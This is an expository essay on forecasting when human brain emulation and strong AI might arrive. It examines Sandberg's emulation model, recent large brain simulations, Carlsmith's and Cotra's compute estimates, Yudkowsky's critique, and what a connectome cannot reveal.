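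The next step is to project how much computing a dollar will buy. Sandberg fitted an S-shaped curve to historical data that Koh and Magee had collected. The curve rises steeply, then levels off, because physical limits must eventually end the trend. In each run, the model draws a random sample of the data points, allowing repeats, and fits a new curve. The hardware is ready in the first year when the budget multiplied by the computing power per dollar reaches the requirement.

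For 2100, the middle 90 percent of these curves range from 1.3 × 10⁹ to 3 × 10⁴⁶ million instructions per second per dollar. The top of that range is absurd, since a dollar's worth of computer would have to outperform 300 kilograms of matter working at a theoretical limit that Sandberg himself cites. These high values probably have little effect on the median date, because in those runs the hardware is ready early and another factor determines the date.

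For the other two requirements, serious research begins at a random time within 30 years of 2014. Scanning then takes about ten years on average, by analogy with sequencing the human genome, with a standard deviation of ten years. Neuroscience, meaning the work of turning a scan into a running model, starts at the same time but has a standard deviation of 30 years. The emulation arrives when the last of the three is ready:

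T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

The median date was 2064. A quarter of the dates fell before 2053 and a quarter after 2080, and only 2.4 percent fell before 2040. Hardware arrived last in 56 percent of cases, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent.

These dates leave out the 20 percent of runs in which the S-curve flattened out before the hardware was good enough for emulation. With those runs included, the date by which half of all runs have produced an emulation falls somewhere between 2064 and 2080. The 20 percent doesn't include the chance that emulation is impossible for some other reason, such as scans that can't capture the relevant detail, because Sandberg assumed that the scientific problems can be solved.

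An earlier version of the model used price data from the economist William Nordhaus, and the paper keeps those results in an appendix. The median was 2059, only five years earlier than in the current version, but the most common bottleneck was neuroscience, at 51 percent, instead of hardware. Hardware's share was lower than in the current version, at 32 percent, and scanning's was higher, at 17 percent.

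The Nordhaus data give the earlier median date, although they imply less progress in computers in the long run. In 51 percent of runs with these data, the hardware never became good enough for an emulation. The median is probably earlier because these were mostly the runs with slow hardware, which would otherwise have given late dates. The remaining runs would then have had good hardware early, so their dates depended on when the neuroscience was ready. Because the two medians are close, they do not show how much the choice of data matters.

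Whether hardware, scanning or neuroscience arrives last also affects how much warning people would get. If hardware comes last, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals, and people can see human emulation approaching as computers get cheaper. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could follow decades of apparent failure, when computers are already far more powerful than one emulation needs. In most of the runs where scanning or neuroscience came last, $1 million would pay for fewer than 1,000 emulations when emulation first arrived, but in a quarter of those runs it would pay for billions. Sandberg questioned how seriously to take such extremes.

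He called the whole model "merely a convolution of given prior distributions", meaning that it combines his own guesses. The 30-year spread for neuroscience is one of these guesses, because no suitable record of progress in neuroscience exists. Only the hardware curve is fitted to historical data, and it drew the strongest criticism.

### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, an economist who has written at length about a future economy of emulated workers, reviewed the earlier version on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He praised the attempt but objected to the S-curve, under which the cost of computing falls to a floor by about 2040 and stays there forever. In many runs, that floor is so high that growing a mind in a womb would always be cheaper than emulating one.

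Hanson found this "crazy implausible". He accepted that physical quantities have limits and that progress in computing may slow down, but not that costs would stop falling while they were still far above those of the brain, which is itself unlikely to be the most efficient computer possible. The model also caps the largest budget at $1 billion, which he took to imply that economic growth had stopped too.

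Sandberg conceded that a physical limit need not set a minimum price, and in an appendix to the later version of his paper he tried a plain exponential curve with no minimum. This pushed the median date for emulation later, to 2115, although removing the minimum might be expected to bring it closer.

| Version of the model | Median | Middle half of dates | Runs where hardware never suffices | Last to arrive |
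|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, Koh and Magee data | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 | 20% | Hardware 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% |
| S-curve, Nordhaus data | 2059 | 2047 to 2074 | 51% | Neuroscience 51%, hardware 32%, scanning 17% |
| Exponential curve | 2115 | 2101 to 2129 | None | Usually hardware |

The exponential gives a later date because it has one growth rate for the entire period. Computing power per dollar grew faster after 2000 than before, and the exponential averages this recent progress with the slower decades, while an S-curve can bend to follow the acceleration. Sandberg could have fitted separate exponentials to different periods, but then he could have got almost any growth rate by choosing where to divide the data.

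The appendix shows that the floor on computing costs didn't make the dates late, but this answers only part of Hanson's objection. He was mainly objecting to the runs in which emulation never happens, and those disappear without the floor, as he would have expected. His point about budgets also stands, although it matters less for the median date. Budgets growing by 3 percent a year would take 78 years to grow tenfold, and on the roadmap's trends a tenfold budget brings the date forward by only four to six years. Budget growth would matter much more if computing costs did hit a floor, because projects could then get more computing power only by spending more.

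Changing only the data and curve moves the median by 56 years, which is a good reason not to present 2064 as a measurement.

### A human-sized simulation

The computers needed for level 4 now more or less exist. The roadmap's slower trend implies that a $1 billion project could have afforded 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in about 2023, and El Capitan is roughly consistent with this. We can therefore look at what people have done with such machines.

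*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known attempt, from Fudan University in Shanghai. The team used 14,012 graphics chips to simulate 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, with 47.8 trillion synapses. One second of brain activity took between 65 and 119 seconds to compute, depending on how often the neurons fired.

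Each neuron was a "leaky integrate-and-fire" model, a version of the simple point neuron in which the summed input slowly leaks away. The synapses didn't change with experience, so the model couldn't learn. It also left out the time a signal takes to travel between neurons. Most neurons outside the cerebellum averaged 1,000 synapses, while real ones may have as many as 10,000.

The wiring came from brain scans of Jianfeng Feng, who led the project. MRI divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and the team gave each voxel a number of neurons in proportion to its grey matter. They estimated how likely two voxels were to be connected from diffusion imaging, which follows the movement of water along nerve fibres but can't show which way signals travel. A voxel of cortex held more than 800,000 model neurons on average. The scans didn't show individual neurons or their connections, so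 the computer connected the neurons within each voxel at random, following rules based on general anatomy.

The team then adjusted the strength of the synapses until the model's activity matched fMRI recordings, which measure changes in blood oxygen. They did this on a smaller model with 200 million neurons and used the resulting statistics to set up the full one. For a brain at rest, the match was very close, with an average correlation of 0.93. But the team had fitted the model to those same signals, so the match is weak evidence that the model works like a brain.

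In a harder test, Feng's team simulated a visual task by fitting the input to the visual area and letting the activity spread through the rest of the model. The correlation was above 0.98 in the fitted area but averaged 0.53 over the whole brain and about 0.35 in the brainstem. That is a respectable result for a model of blood flow, but matching such slow signals doesn't make the simulation an emulation.

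*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer simulation with twice as many synapses. It ran 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The number of synapses is now within the usual range of estimates for a human brain, but the wiring still comes from MRI and diffusion imaging. In four years, the simulated brain became larger and the computing more efficient, but knowledge of how the brain's neurons connect hardly changed.

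### Memory and communication

CerebroSim sustained 24 petaFLOP/s, or 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. That is roughly 1 percent of the theoretical peak for the part of LineShine it used, which is about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. The Fudan simulation was slow for a similar reason, as its chips spent much of their time waiting for data from one another.

Brains are hard to simulate on supercomputers because a neuron sends brief signals to thousands of other neurons, which may be stored anywhere in the machine. In CerebroSim, the average message was 357 bytes, while the machine's network works best with messages of several thousand bytes. Feng and colleagues dealt with this partly by bundling messages going the same way. They also used the natural delays between neurons to send some signals before they were due.

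The simulation saved memory by regenerating many of its synapses whenever it used them, instead of storing them all. This worked because the wiring was random, so a formula that always gives the same pseudo-random result could reproduce it. No formula will regenerate the wiring of a scanned brain, so an emulation would have to store every synapse and update it as the brain learned. A simulation with invented wiring therefore makes the computing look easier than it would be for an emulation of the same size.

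The 2008 roadmap predicted that processing power would be a harder problem than memory, and Sandberg left memory out of his model because he assumed there would be enough of it years before the processors were ready. Instead, memory has lagged behind processing. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing speed has grown about threefold, memory speed 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. El Capitan has 42,400 times the processing power of the Earth Simulator, a leading Japanese supercomputer of 2004, but only 540 times the memory.

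Simulating a human brain today with even the simplest model neurons would take 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes (1,000 to 3,000 terabytes) of memory, or about 20,000 modern graphics chips, according to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). Zanichelli and colleagues, whose survey Schons helped to lead, also considered a more detailed model, in which every neuron has five compartments and the synapses change briefly with use. They estimated that it would need a machine in the class of Colossus, the AI cluster that xAI built with 100,000 chips. Neither model could form lasting memories, because both leave out long-term changes in the synapses.

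Estimates of the computing power needed are uncertain. For a mouse brain, the survey gives about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, while Schons's essay gives 50 to 100 times as much. The estimates also depend heavily on how finely the modeller divides a neuron. The roadmap's level 5 assumes about 10,000 compartments per neuron, 2,000 times as many as the survey's detailed model, although both use similar equations. At the roadmap's rates of progress, that difference shifts the date by 12 to 21 years.

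Better software could reduce the computing power an emulation needs. Most simulations update every neuron and synapse at fixed intervals, often 10,000 times a second. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this would cut the computing by a factor of a hundred or more, because most neurons are silent most of the time. The reduction is smaller in dense networks whose neurons fire often, and few of the programs neuroscientists use can work this way yet.

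### Why nearly enough hardware hasn't produced an emulation

A computer runs a simulated brain just as fast whether or not the wiring is correct. The main obstacle to emulation is a shortage of biological data. According to Schons, even a simple model neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of values that must be set from such data.

For some small animals, the hardware date has already passed without an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated in 2008 that computers could already run a fairly detailed emulation of a honey bee, which has 950,000 neurons, but nobody has produced one. A simulation of a fruit fly's neurons now fits on a gaming computer, but the best models of the whole fly brain still reproduce only a few behaviours, such as feeding and grooming.

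The worm *C. elegans* is the strongest counterexample to forecasts that date brain emulation from hardware alone. It has about 300 neurons, and according to Schons a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons. Researchers published its connectome, or wiring diagram, in 1986. If computing power and a wiring diagram were enough, they could have emulated the worm 40 years ago, but there is still no good model of its whole nervous system. One reason is that researchers have never recorded more than about half of its neurons at once, because the worm twists too much for the microscope to follow them.

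The 40 years are longer than the 30-year spread that Sandberg allowed for the neuroscience of the human brain. His model may therefore be too optimistic about neuroscience, in which case hardware would be the last requirement to be met less often than his main result suggests. But Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so some of the worm's delay must come from lack of effort. More researchers and better microscopes could shorten that kind of delay, but cheaper chips would do little to help.

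## Does the computing power needed for emulation tell us when AI will arrive?

Some early forecasters expected strong AI around the time computers matched the human brain's computing power. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated that power by extrapolating from the retina, predicted both for around 2010. Computers reached the level he estimated on schedule, but strong AI had not arrived by then.

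An emulation date starts from a more detailed account of the brain, but most of that detail is irrelevant to AI, so it doesn't make the date better evidence of when AI will arrive. Strong AI could arrive before or after the year when somebody can first afford the computer for an emulation. An estimate of when the necessary scanning and neuroscience will also be ready does give a latest date for strong AI, but so far that date is distant.

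### What an emulation gets for free

A working emulation of an adult would already know a language and a profession, because the scan would have copied the results of decades of learning. The project would not have to pay for that learning, whereas a company that trains a model has to pay for everything the model learns.

Training a model takes far more computation than using it once trained, because training involves running the model an enormous number of times. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. The FLOP/s needed to run a mind therefore don't determine how much computation is needed to train one. A forecaster also has to know how long the training must last, which a brain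 scan can't show.

Training a language model takes data as well as computing power. People read about three or four words a second, so someone reading nonstop for 30 years would read three or four billion words. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, found that the large downloadable language models from China had all trained on trillions of tokens, hundreds of times as much text. An emulation project doesn't need all that text, but it does need brain tissue, recordings and equations for neurons, which language models don't use. Progress on either set of requirements can stall while progress on the other is fast.

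### Doing the brain's job without copying the brain

An emulation has to reproduce the brain's mechanisms, while an AI only has to perform the same tasks. Carlsmith compares building such an AI to building a second bridge across a river. If the first bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) lists several reasons to expect a more efficient design for intelligence than the brain's. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to rely on huge numbers of neurons working in parallel. A chip can do billions of operations one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate many slow parallel ones, but the reverse often doesn't work, so some tasks that take a brain a lot of computation should take a chip much less. The brain also uses about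 half a million times as much energy for its computation as physics requires.

Yudkowsky accepts that uploading a particular human might require simulating the flow of neurotransmitters in extra detail, but he finds it very hard to believe that intelligence requires every such detail. This seems right, since current AI models write software and prove theorems without simulating ion channels.

### Carlsmith's estimate

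In his report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith tried to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts. Open Philanthropy wanted the estimate for its AI forecasts.

His main method starts from the brain's mechanisms. In the simplest version, a forecaster counts how often signals cross synapses and assigns some computation to each crossing. The physicist Max Tegmark, for example, multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ connections per neuron and one firing per second to get 10¹⁵ crossings per second. More elaborate versions add computation for learning or for what happens inside a neuron's branches.

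Carlsmith compared these figures with three other kinds of estimate. One takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, such as the retina, and scales up the computing power they use to the whole brain. Another uses Landauer's principle, a physical law that sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most roughly 10²² bits per second. The last infers computing power from how much information moves around the brain, but he hadn't checked those estimates and gave them little attention.

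He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and found mechanistic estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10 percent. These probabilities are his own judgments, and he warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on the matter.

The more detailed of the two human brain models that Zanichelli and colleagues considered would need 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 14,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. The two estimates don't conflict, because the larger one includes computation for tracking voltages and ion channels, which an AI may not need.

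Carlsmith also distinguishes between the FLOP/s needed by some possible program and the FLOP/s needed by a program that engineers could actually find. A very efficient program might be possible in principle but almost impossible to discover. In 2020 a $10,000 graphics chip could do about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could do about 4 × 10¹⁷. If his central estimate is right, the hardware to run a human-level AI already existed and only the software was missing. He said that his figures did not imply that such an AI would arrive soon.

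### A lifetime as a training run

The simplest way to turn a running cost into a training cost is to treat a human life as the training:

C = F × t

Here C is the training computation in FLOP, F is the brain's computing power in FLOP/s, and t is the learning time in seconds. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gives 10²⁴ FLOP. The detailed emulation figure gives 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

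If training runs grow fourfold a year, the wait between the two is log 14,000 / log 4, or about seven years. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which would make the wait about six years. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of four to six for that rate, so the wait would be between five and seven years. It could become longer, because the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. Training runs can't keep growing fivefold unless each uses a larger share of the chips or lasts longer. If they grew 2.5-fold a year, the wait would be more than ten years.

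Training runs had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by the spring of 2022. Rahman and colleagues report that the first two models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP were DeepMind's Go programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, in 2017. GPT-3 reached that scale in 2020. Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, and GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ in 2023. Epoch AI has since identified 33 publicly disclosed models that took at least 10²⁵. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or 500 of these human lifetimes.

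PaLM could not do most of the intellectual work that people do, so a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the methods of 2022. One possible reason is that Carlsmith's figure is too low. Another is that the calculation leaves out the computation done by evolution, which gave newborns brains already well suited to learning. Models may also learn less from each operation of training than a child does from each operation of its brain.

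If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year from PaLM, a training run will reach 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in late 2027. This calculation assumes that an AI needs as much computation as simulating 30 years of ion channel activity, but no AI company trains models that way. Many people now expect strong AI around then for other reasons, and if it did arrive in 2027, the match with this calculation would be a coincidence.

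### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra used Carlsmith's work in a much more elaborate forecast, a draft report for Open Philanthropy called *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI stands for transformative AI, which she defined as a model that, if people ran many copies of it, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI has published a step-by-step explanation of her method.

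Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods. Nobody knew, so she used six biological comparisons, or "anchors", and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | How it turns biology into training computation | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation done by one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network with the brain's computing power, and feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
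| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with feedback after weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Genome | The brain's computing power, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | Computation done by all our ancestors' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

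The remaining 10 percent covered the possibility that all six were much too low.

The lifetime anchor is the calculation above with a large upward correction. Cotra made the correction partly because the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. A lower figure would also have meant that transformative AI might need no more computation than DeepMind had already spent on AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Her corrected median of 10²⁸ is very close to the detailed emulation figure of 1.4 × 10²⁸, but the two figures are otherwise unrelated.

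For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm. This anchor treats evolution as an extremely wasteful search for a good brain design.

The neural network anchors carry most of the weight. They start from a model that does as much computation per "subjective second" as a brain does per second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person takes in during one second. The training cost is then:

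C = F × H × D

F is the FLOP per subjective second. D is the number of training examples, which Cotra estimated from the number of parameters using scaling laws. H is the effective horizon, the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost at once, while learning to run a company might involve waiting years for feedback. Each step from a short to a medium to a long horizon multiplies H by a thousand and the median estimate of training compute by about three hundred. Cotra called the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

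The genome anchor uses the same formula with a long horizon but far fewer parameters, so training requires fewer examples. The premise is that training will resemble evolution, which shaped a compact genome through rare and delayed feedback.

To get a date, Cotra compared these requirements with the computation a project could afford. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the requirement every two to three years. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years from 2025, up to 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy. The model gave an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

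Cotra used the brain only to guess the size of a trained network. Replacing Carlsmith's figure in her formula with the emulation figure would raise the neural network anchors by much more than 14,000-fold, because a network with more computing power would also have more parameters and need more training examples. Only someone who thought an AI had to reproduce the brain's mechanisms would have a reason to make this substitution.

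### When software arrives after hardware

A more careful version of the inference from hardware to AI allows time for writing the software. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) describes one such argument, which several prominent AI researchers had presented. According to this argument, cheap computers will exceed the brain's processing power within several decades, and researchers will then probably need no more than another two decades to write the software. Human-level AI would therefore probably arrive before 2060.

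The weak step in the argument is its assumption about how soon AI would follow once there is enough computing power. Moravec's side can argue that evolution found human intelligence without any foresight, so engineers with as much computing power should manage it without too much trouble. Yudkowsky replies that, if so, supercomputers should have matched the vision and agility of spiders long ago.

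In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about the paper, Sandberg wrote that computing capacity had grown a billionfold between 1970 and 2010 and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but machines hadn't become more intelligent at anything like that rate. Better hardware had helped with chess and computer vision, but better software often brought bigger improvements. He suspected that progress depended on rare insights and on experiments that had to be done in sequence. If so, 10,000 researchers working for one year would probably achieve less than 1,000 working for ten.

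Machine learning has since weakened this objection but not removed it. As Carlsmith notes, training turns computation and data into software that nobody would have known how to write. More hardware can therefore shorten the wait for software, but this depends on the hardware available for training. The computing power needed to run a brain, or an emulation of one, is still the wrong quantity for forecasting when AI will arrive.

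Shulman and Sandberg were mainly interested in what happens after the first human-level AI. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, the first AI will need nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, so they won't be able to run many copies. If software is last, computers will already be much more powerful than one AI needs, and its makers will be able to run many copies at once. Sandberg calls this surplus a "hardware overhang".

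Trained models don't fit this division well, because a company with barely enough computing power to train one has enough to run many. If a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, is spread over 100 days, the company's machines average about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Ignoring memory limits, the same machines could run nearly 60,000 AIs at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, but only four of the detailed emulations. So there can be surplus computing power even when computing power was the limit, and the surplus would be much larger for trained AI than for early emulations.

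### When an emulation date does limit the date of AI

There is a good argument in the other direction. An emulation of a capable human would itself be a human-level machine. If people will be able to emulate brains by a certain year, then human-level machines will exist by that year, whether or not anyone finds a better way to build them. In symbols:

T_machine ≤ T_emulation

This is correct, and it is the one solid connection between the two kinds of forecast. But emulation also depends on scanning and neuroscience, which may not be ready until decades after the hardware is. The hardware to emulate the worm *C. elegans* has been available for about 40 years, and no one has yet emulated it. A hardware date on its own therefore never gives a latest date for strong AI.

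The computing power needed for emulation doesn't give an earliest date for AI either. An emulation can't run until a powerful enough computer exists, but an AI that needs only a fraction of that computing power can arrive well before then.

Even a date that includes scanning and neuroscience holds only if emulation is possible, somebody pays for it, and the copies are cheap and varied enough to meet the forecaster's definition of strong AI. The date is also a range of possible dates, so the limit applies to probabilities. The chance of human-level machines by a given year can't be lower than the chance of a working emulation by then. In the main version of Sandberg's 2014 model, about 2 percent of all runs produced an emulation before 2040, so a forecaster who trusts that model should give human-level machines at least a 2 percent chance by 2040. Almost everyone who forecasts AI today would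 already give a higher chance than that, so the limit doesn't change their forecasts.

Brain emulation could start to matter for forecasts of AI if progress in AI stopped for a long time while neuroscience kept advancing. Someone who believed that trained models could never reach human level would then have to explain why emulation couldn't reach it either.

### Yudkowsky's attack on biological comparisons

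In a 2021 essay, Yudkowsky argues that no quantity taken from biology, including the computing power needed for emulation, can be used to predict when strong AI will arrive. He cites Moravec's and Cotra's forecasts as examples of this mistake.

Yudkowsky says the timing of strong AI depends on three factors: the computing power available, the state of knowledge about how to build AI, and the computing power an AI would require at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, have no good measure of the second, and know almost nothing about the third. He thinks they study hardware because it is the part they can see.

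Yudkowsky's best-known argument is an analogy with energy. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that strong AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy too differently for the comparison to be useful. Yudkowsky says that they use computation just as differently, and that people take the computing comparison seriously only because they know less about how brains and chips use computation.

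This is a strong objection to Moravec's forecast, and to anyone who treats an emulation's FLOP/s as a requirement for AI. It is weaker against the part of Cotra's method that deals with training. Scaling laws show that more training computation reliably lowers a model's prediction error, whereas no similar law connects intelligence to a computer's power supply. But scaling laws don't show how much computation is enough, and Cotra could base her estimate of that only on the brain.

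Yudkowsky also objected that Cotra's estimates were more likely to be too high than too low, because they relied on the best methods known at the time and researchers would keep looking for ones that needed less computation. He gave the evolution anchor as an example, since nobody would re-run evolution after finding a better method. Cotra had allowed for better algorithms by steadily reducing the computation required, but he thought this couldn't represent the invention of a different approach. Her assumptions seemed to him to imply that the techniques of 2006 could match the AI of 2021 with about 50 times the computation, which he found absurd.

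Finally, he cited Platt's law, the half-joking rule that every forecast puts strong AI 30 years away. Cotra's 2020 report gave 2050.

One reply is that the anchors are meant as a rough upper limit. Training one giant network is an expensive, brute-force way to build transformative AI, so by the time it is affordable, somebody will have succeeded that way or by a cheaper route. This argument has the same form as the one about emulation and a similar weakness, because it works only if the brute-force method would succeed. Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He suspected that the exact GPT design, scaled up with the training techniques of the time, would stop improving at a level not much better than he expected from GPT-4. It's hard to say whether he was right, because companies changed their training methods as they scaled up.

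Platt's law, the observation that forecasters keep putting AI about the same number of years away, doesn't show that any particular forecast is wrong. "A few decades" was a fairly good answer for much of the time people were giving it. Moravec's forecast was too early, but it was closer than any that put human-level machines centuries away.

### How the anchors have fared

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewed the forecast six years later in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). By then, he no longer found a median in the 2050s plausible. Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. Alexander thinks she was right to treat computation as the main driver of progress, and he attributes most of the error to one number.

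He relied on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared the forecast's inputs with Epoch AI's data and projections. Cotra had expected effective compute (computation and better algorithms combined) to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but Crox put the growth at 10.7-fold. Her assumptions about spending and chip prices were fairly close. Her large error was in algorithms, which improved about threefold a year rather than the roughly 1.3-fold she had expected.

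Cotra said she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her main source, a study by Hernandez and Brown, found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, fell 44-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers couldn't practise directly on a task that no model could yet do. Later research suggested that methods instead improve faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones where researchers have already found most of the efficiency gains.

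Alexander describes the distance to be covered as about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of 10¹². Growth of 3.6-fold a year would cover it in about 22 years, and growth of 10.7-fold in about 12. Counting from 2020, the date moves from 2042 to 2032. By contrast, a tenfold error in the training requirement moves the date by less than two years at the slower rate and by about one year at the faster. An error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date further in the neural network anchors, because it also changes the number of training examples. In the simpler lifetime calculation, the 14,000-fold difference between Carlsmith's figure and the detailed emulation moves the date by only about four years at the faster rate.

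Crox got a similar result from a proper model, Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's forecast. Davidson included AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. With Epoch AI's growth rates, his model gave 2030.

Alexander adds that the choice of anchors made little difference. The extreme ones roughly cancelled out, and keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would have barely changed the result. That could mean that Cotra's averaging worked or that she was lucky, and he doesn't claim to know which. Nobody can check until strong AI arrives and the computation that went into it can be counted. The corrected date of 2030 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Crox chose the new inputs after seeing five more years of data.

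Alexander concludes that nothing as drastic as the new approach Yudkowsky predicted has happened. He thinks the reasoning models of 2024 changed the trend too little to upset a forecast that spans so many orders of magnitude. This probably gives Yudkowsky too little credit, because much of the progress between 2023 and 2025 came from reinforcement learning and reasoning, and Cotra's calculation included neither. But both built on large trained networks, so her basic picture survived. Alexander does accept Yudkowsky's broader argument that strong AI would come before 2050 either way, because researchers would look for faster methods if the existing ones turned out to be too slow.

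Two other critics came closer to finding the error in advance. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that such an elaborate model depended on only one or two inputs, and mentioned in passing that its figure for algorithmic progress had little support. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did, and noticed that she had entered their rate of improvement as a single value rather than a range. Her model therefore accounted for uncertainty about how much computing power the brain implies training would need, but left out most of the uncertainty about how quickly people would get better at training. As a result, it gave AI less than a 10 percent chance of arriving as early as many forecasters now consider most likely.

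## What is still unknown once every connection in a brain has been mapped?

A complete map of a brain's connections would show which neurons can signal to which others through synapses. It would not show how strong each signal is, how readily each neuron responds, or how the connections change when the animal learns, all of which an emulation needs. A laboratory could therefore map every connection in a human brain and still be decades away from emulating it, as has already happened with the worm *C. elegans*.

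### What an electron microscope misses

Electron microscopes can resolve a neuron's thinnest branches and individual synapses, but Zanichelli and colleagues point out that they capture very little about the molecules there, which set most of the values in the equations used to model a neuron.

One unknown is synaptic strength, or how much a signal from one neuron changes the voltage of the next. Researchers can estimate it from a synapse's size, which they measured for a 2019 map of the worm by counting the consecutive sections each synapse ran through. But a large synapse isn't always a strong one. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) also warn in *Connectomes*, a review mainly about fruit flies, that synapse counts do not translate directly into strengths.

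A map of connections also leaves out the receptors, the molecules on the receiving neuron that detect the chemical released at a synapse. Receptors help to determine whether the signal excites the neuron or inhibits it. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the worm. The neuron SAAD releases acetylcholine, which excites many neurons, but it inhibits its partner OLL because OLL has an acetylcholine receptor that lets chloride through the membrane. Some mammalian neurons release both an excitatory and an inhibitory chemical, which makes their effect even harder to guess from anatomy.

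Ion channels, the pores in a neuron's membrane, determine whether a neuron stays quiet, fires steadily or fires in bursts. Researchers usually study them by attaching a fine electrode to a living cell, and they can do this with only one or a few cells at a time. In the worm, they have recorded only a small subset of the channels this way, so the volunteers behind the OpenWorm simulation had to infer many of the channels' values from other species.

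Neuromodulators can act on neurons that have no synapse with the cell that released them, so a wiring diagram doesn't show where they go. They are also hard to track in living animals. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, existing sensors cover only a small fraction of the hundreds of known signals.

### How one missing number changes the activity

A very simple model shows why these gaps matter. Take a group of neurons that excite one another, and let x be their activity above its resting level:

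τ dx/dt = −x + g·w·x

The term −x makes the activity die away, and τ sets how fast. The term g·w·x is the excitation that the group sends back to itself. Here w is the strength of the wiring, which we can generously assume the map gives exactly. The gain g is how strongly the neurons respond to a given input. It depends on ion channels, receptors and neuromodulators, so the map doesn't give it. The solution is:

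x(t) = x(0) · e^(−(1 − gw)t/τ)

Suppose that τ is 20 milliseconds and the map gives w = 1. If g is 0.9, the activity fades with a time constant of 20 / 0.1 = 200 milliseconds, and less than 1 percent remains after a second. If g is 1.1, the activity grows by a factor of 2.7 every 200 milliseconds. After a second it is about 150 times as large, and it keeps growing without limit because the equation leaves out the maximum firing rate of real neurons. If g is exactly 1, the activity stays constant, so the group could hold a short-term memory. The three circuits behave quite differently, even though they have the same wiring diagram and their gains differ by only about 20 percent.

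Large networks can change just as abruptly. *Weight statistics controls dynamics in recurrent neural networks* describes a 1988 prediction that a network's activity switches from steady to chaotic when the gain passes a critical value. In a chaotic network, tiny differences in the starting state grow until two runs no longer resemble each other.

Brains are probably less fragile than this. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* reports that simulated networks became much less sensitive to gain when confined to a small, fixed set of activity patterns. Living neurons also adjust their ion channels and synapses to keep their activity in a workable range. An emulation that reproduced this self-regulation might correct some of its makers' errors in the gain, but the connection map doesn't contain the rules of self-regulation either.

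### Different circuits with the same rhythm

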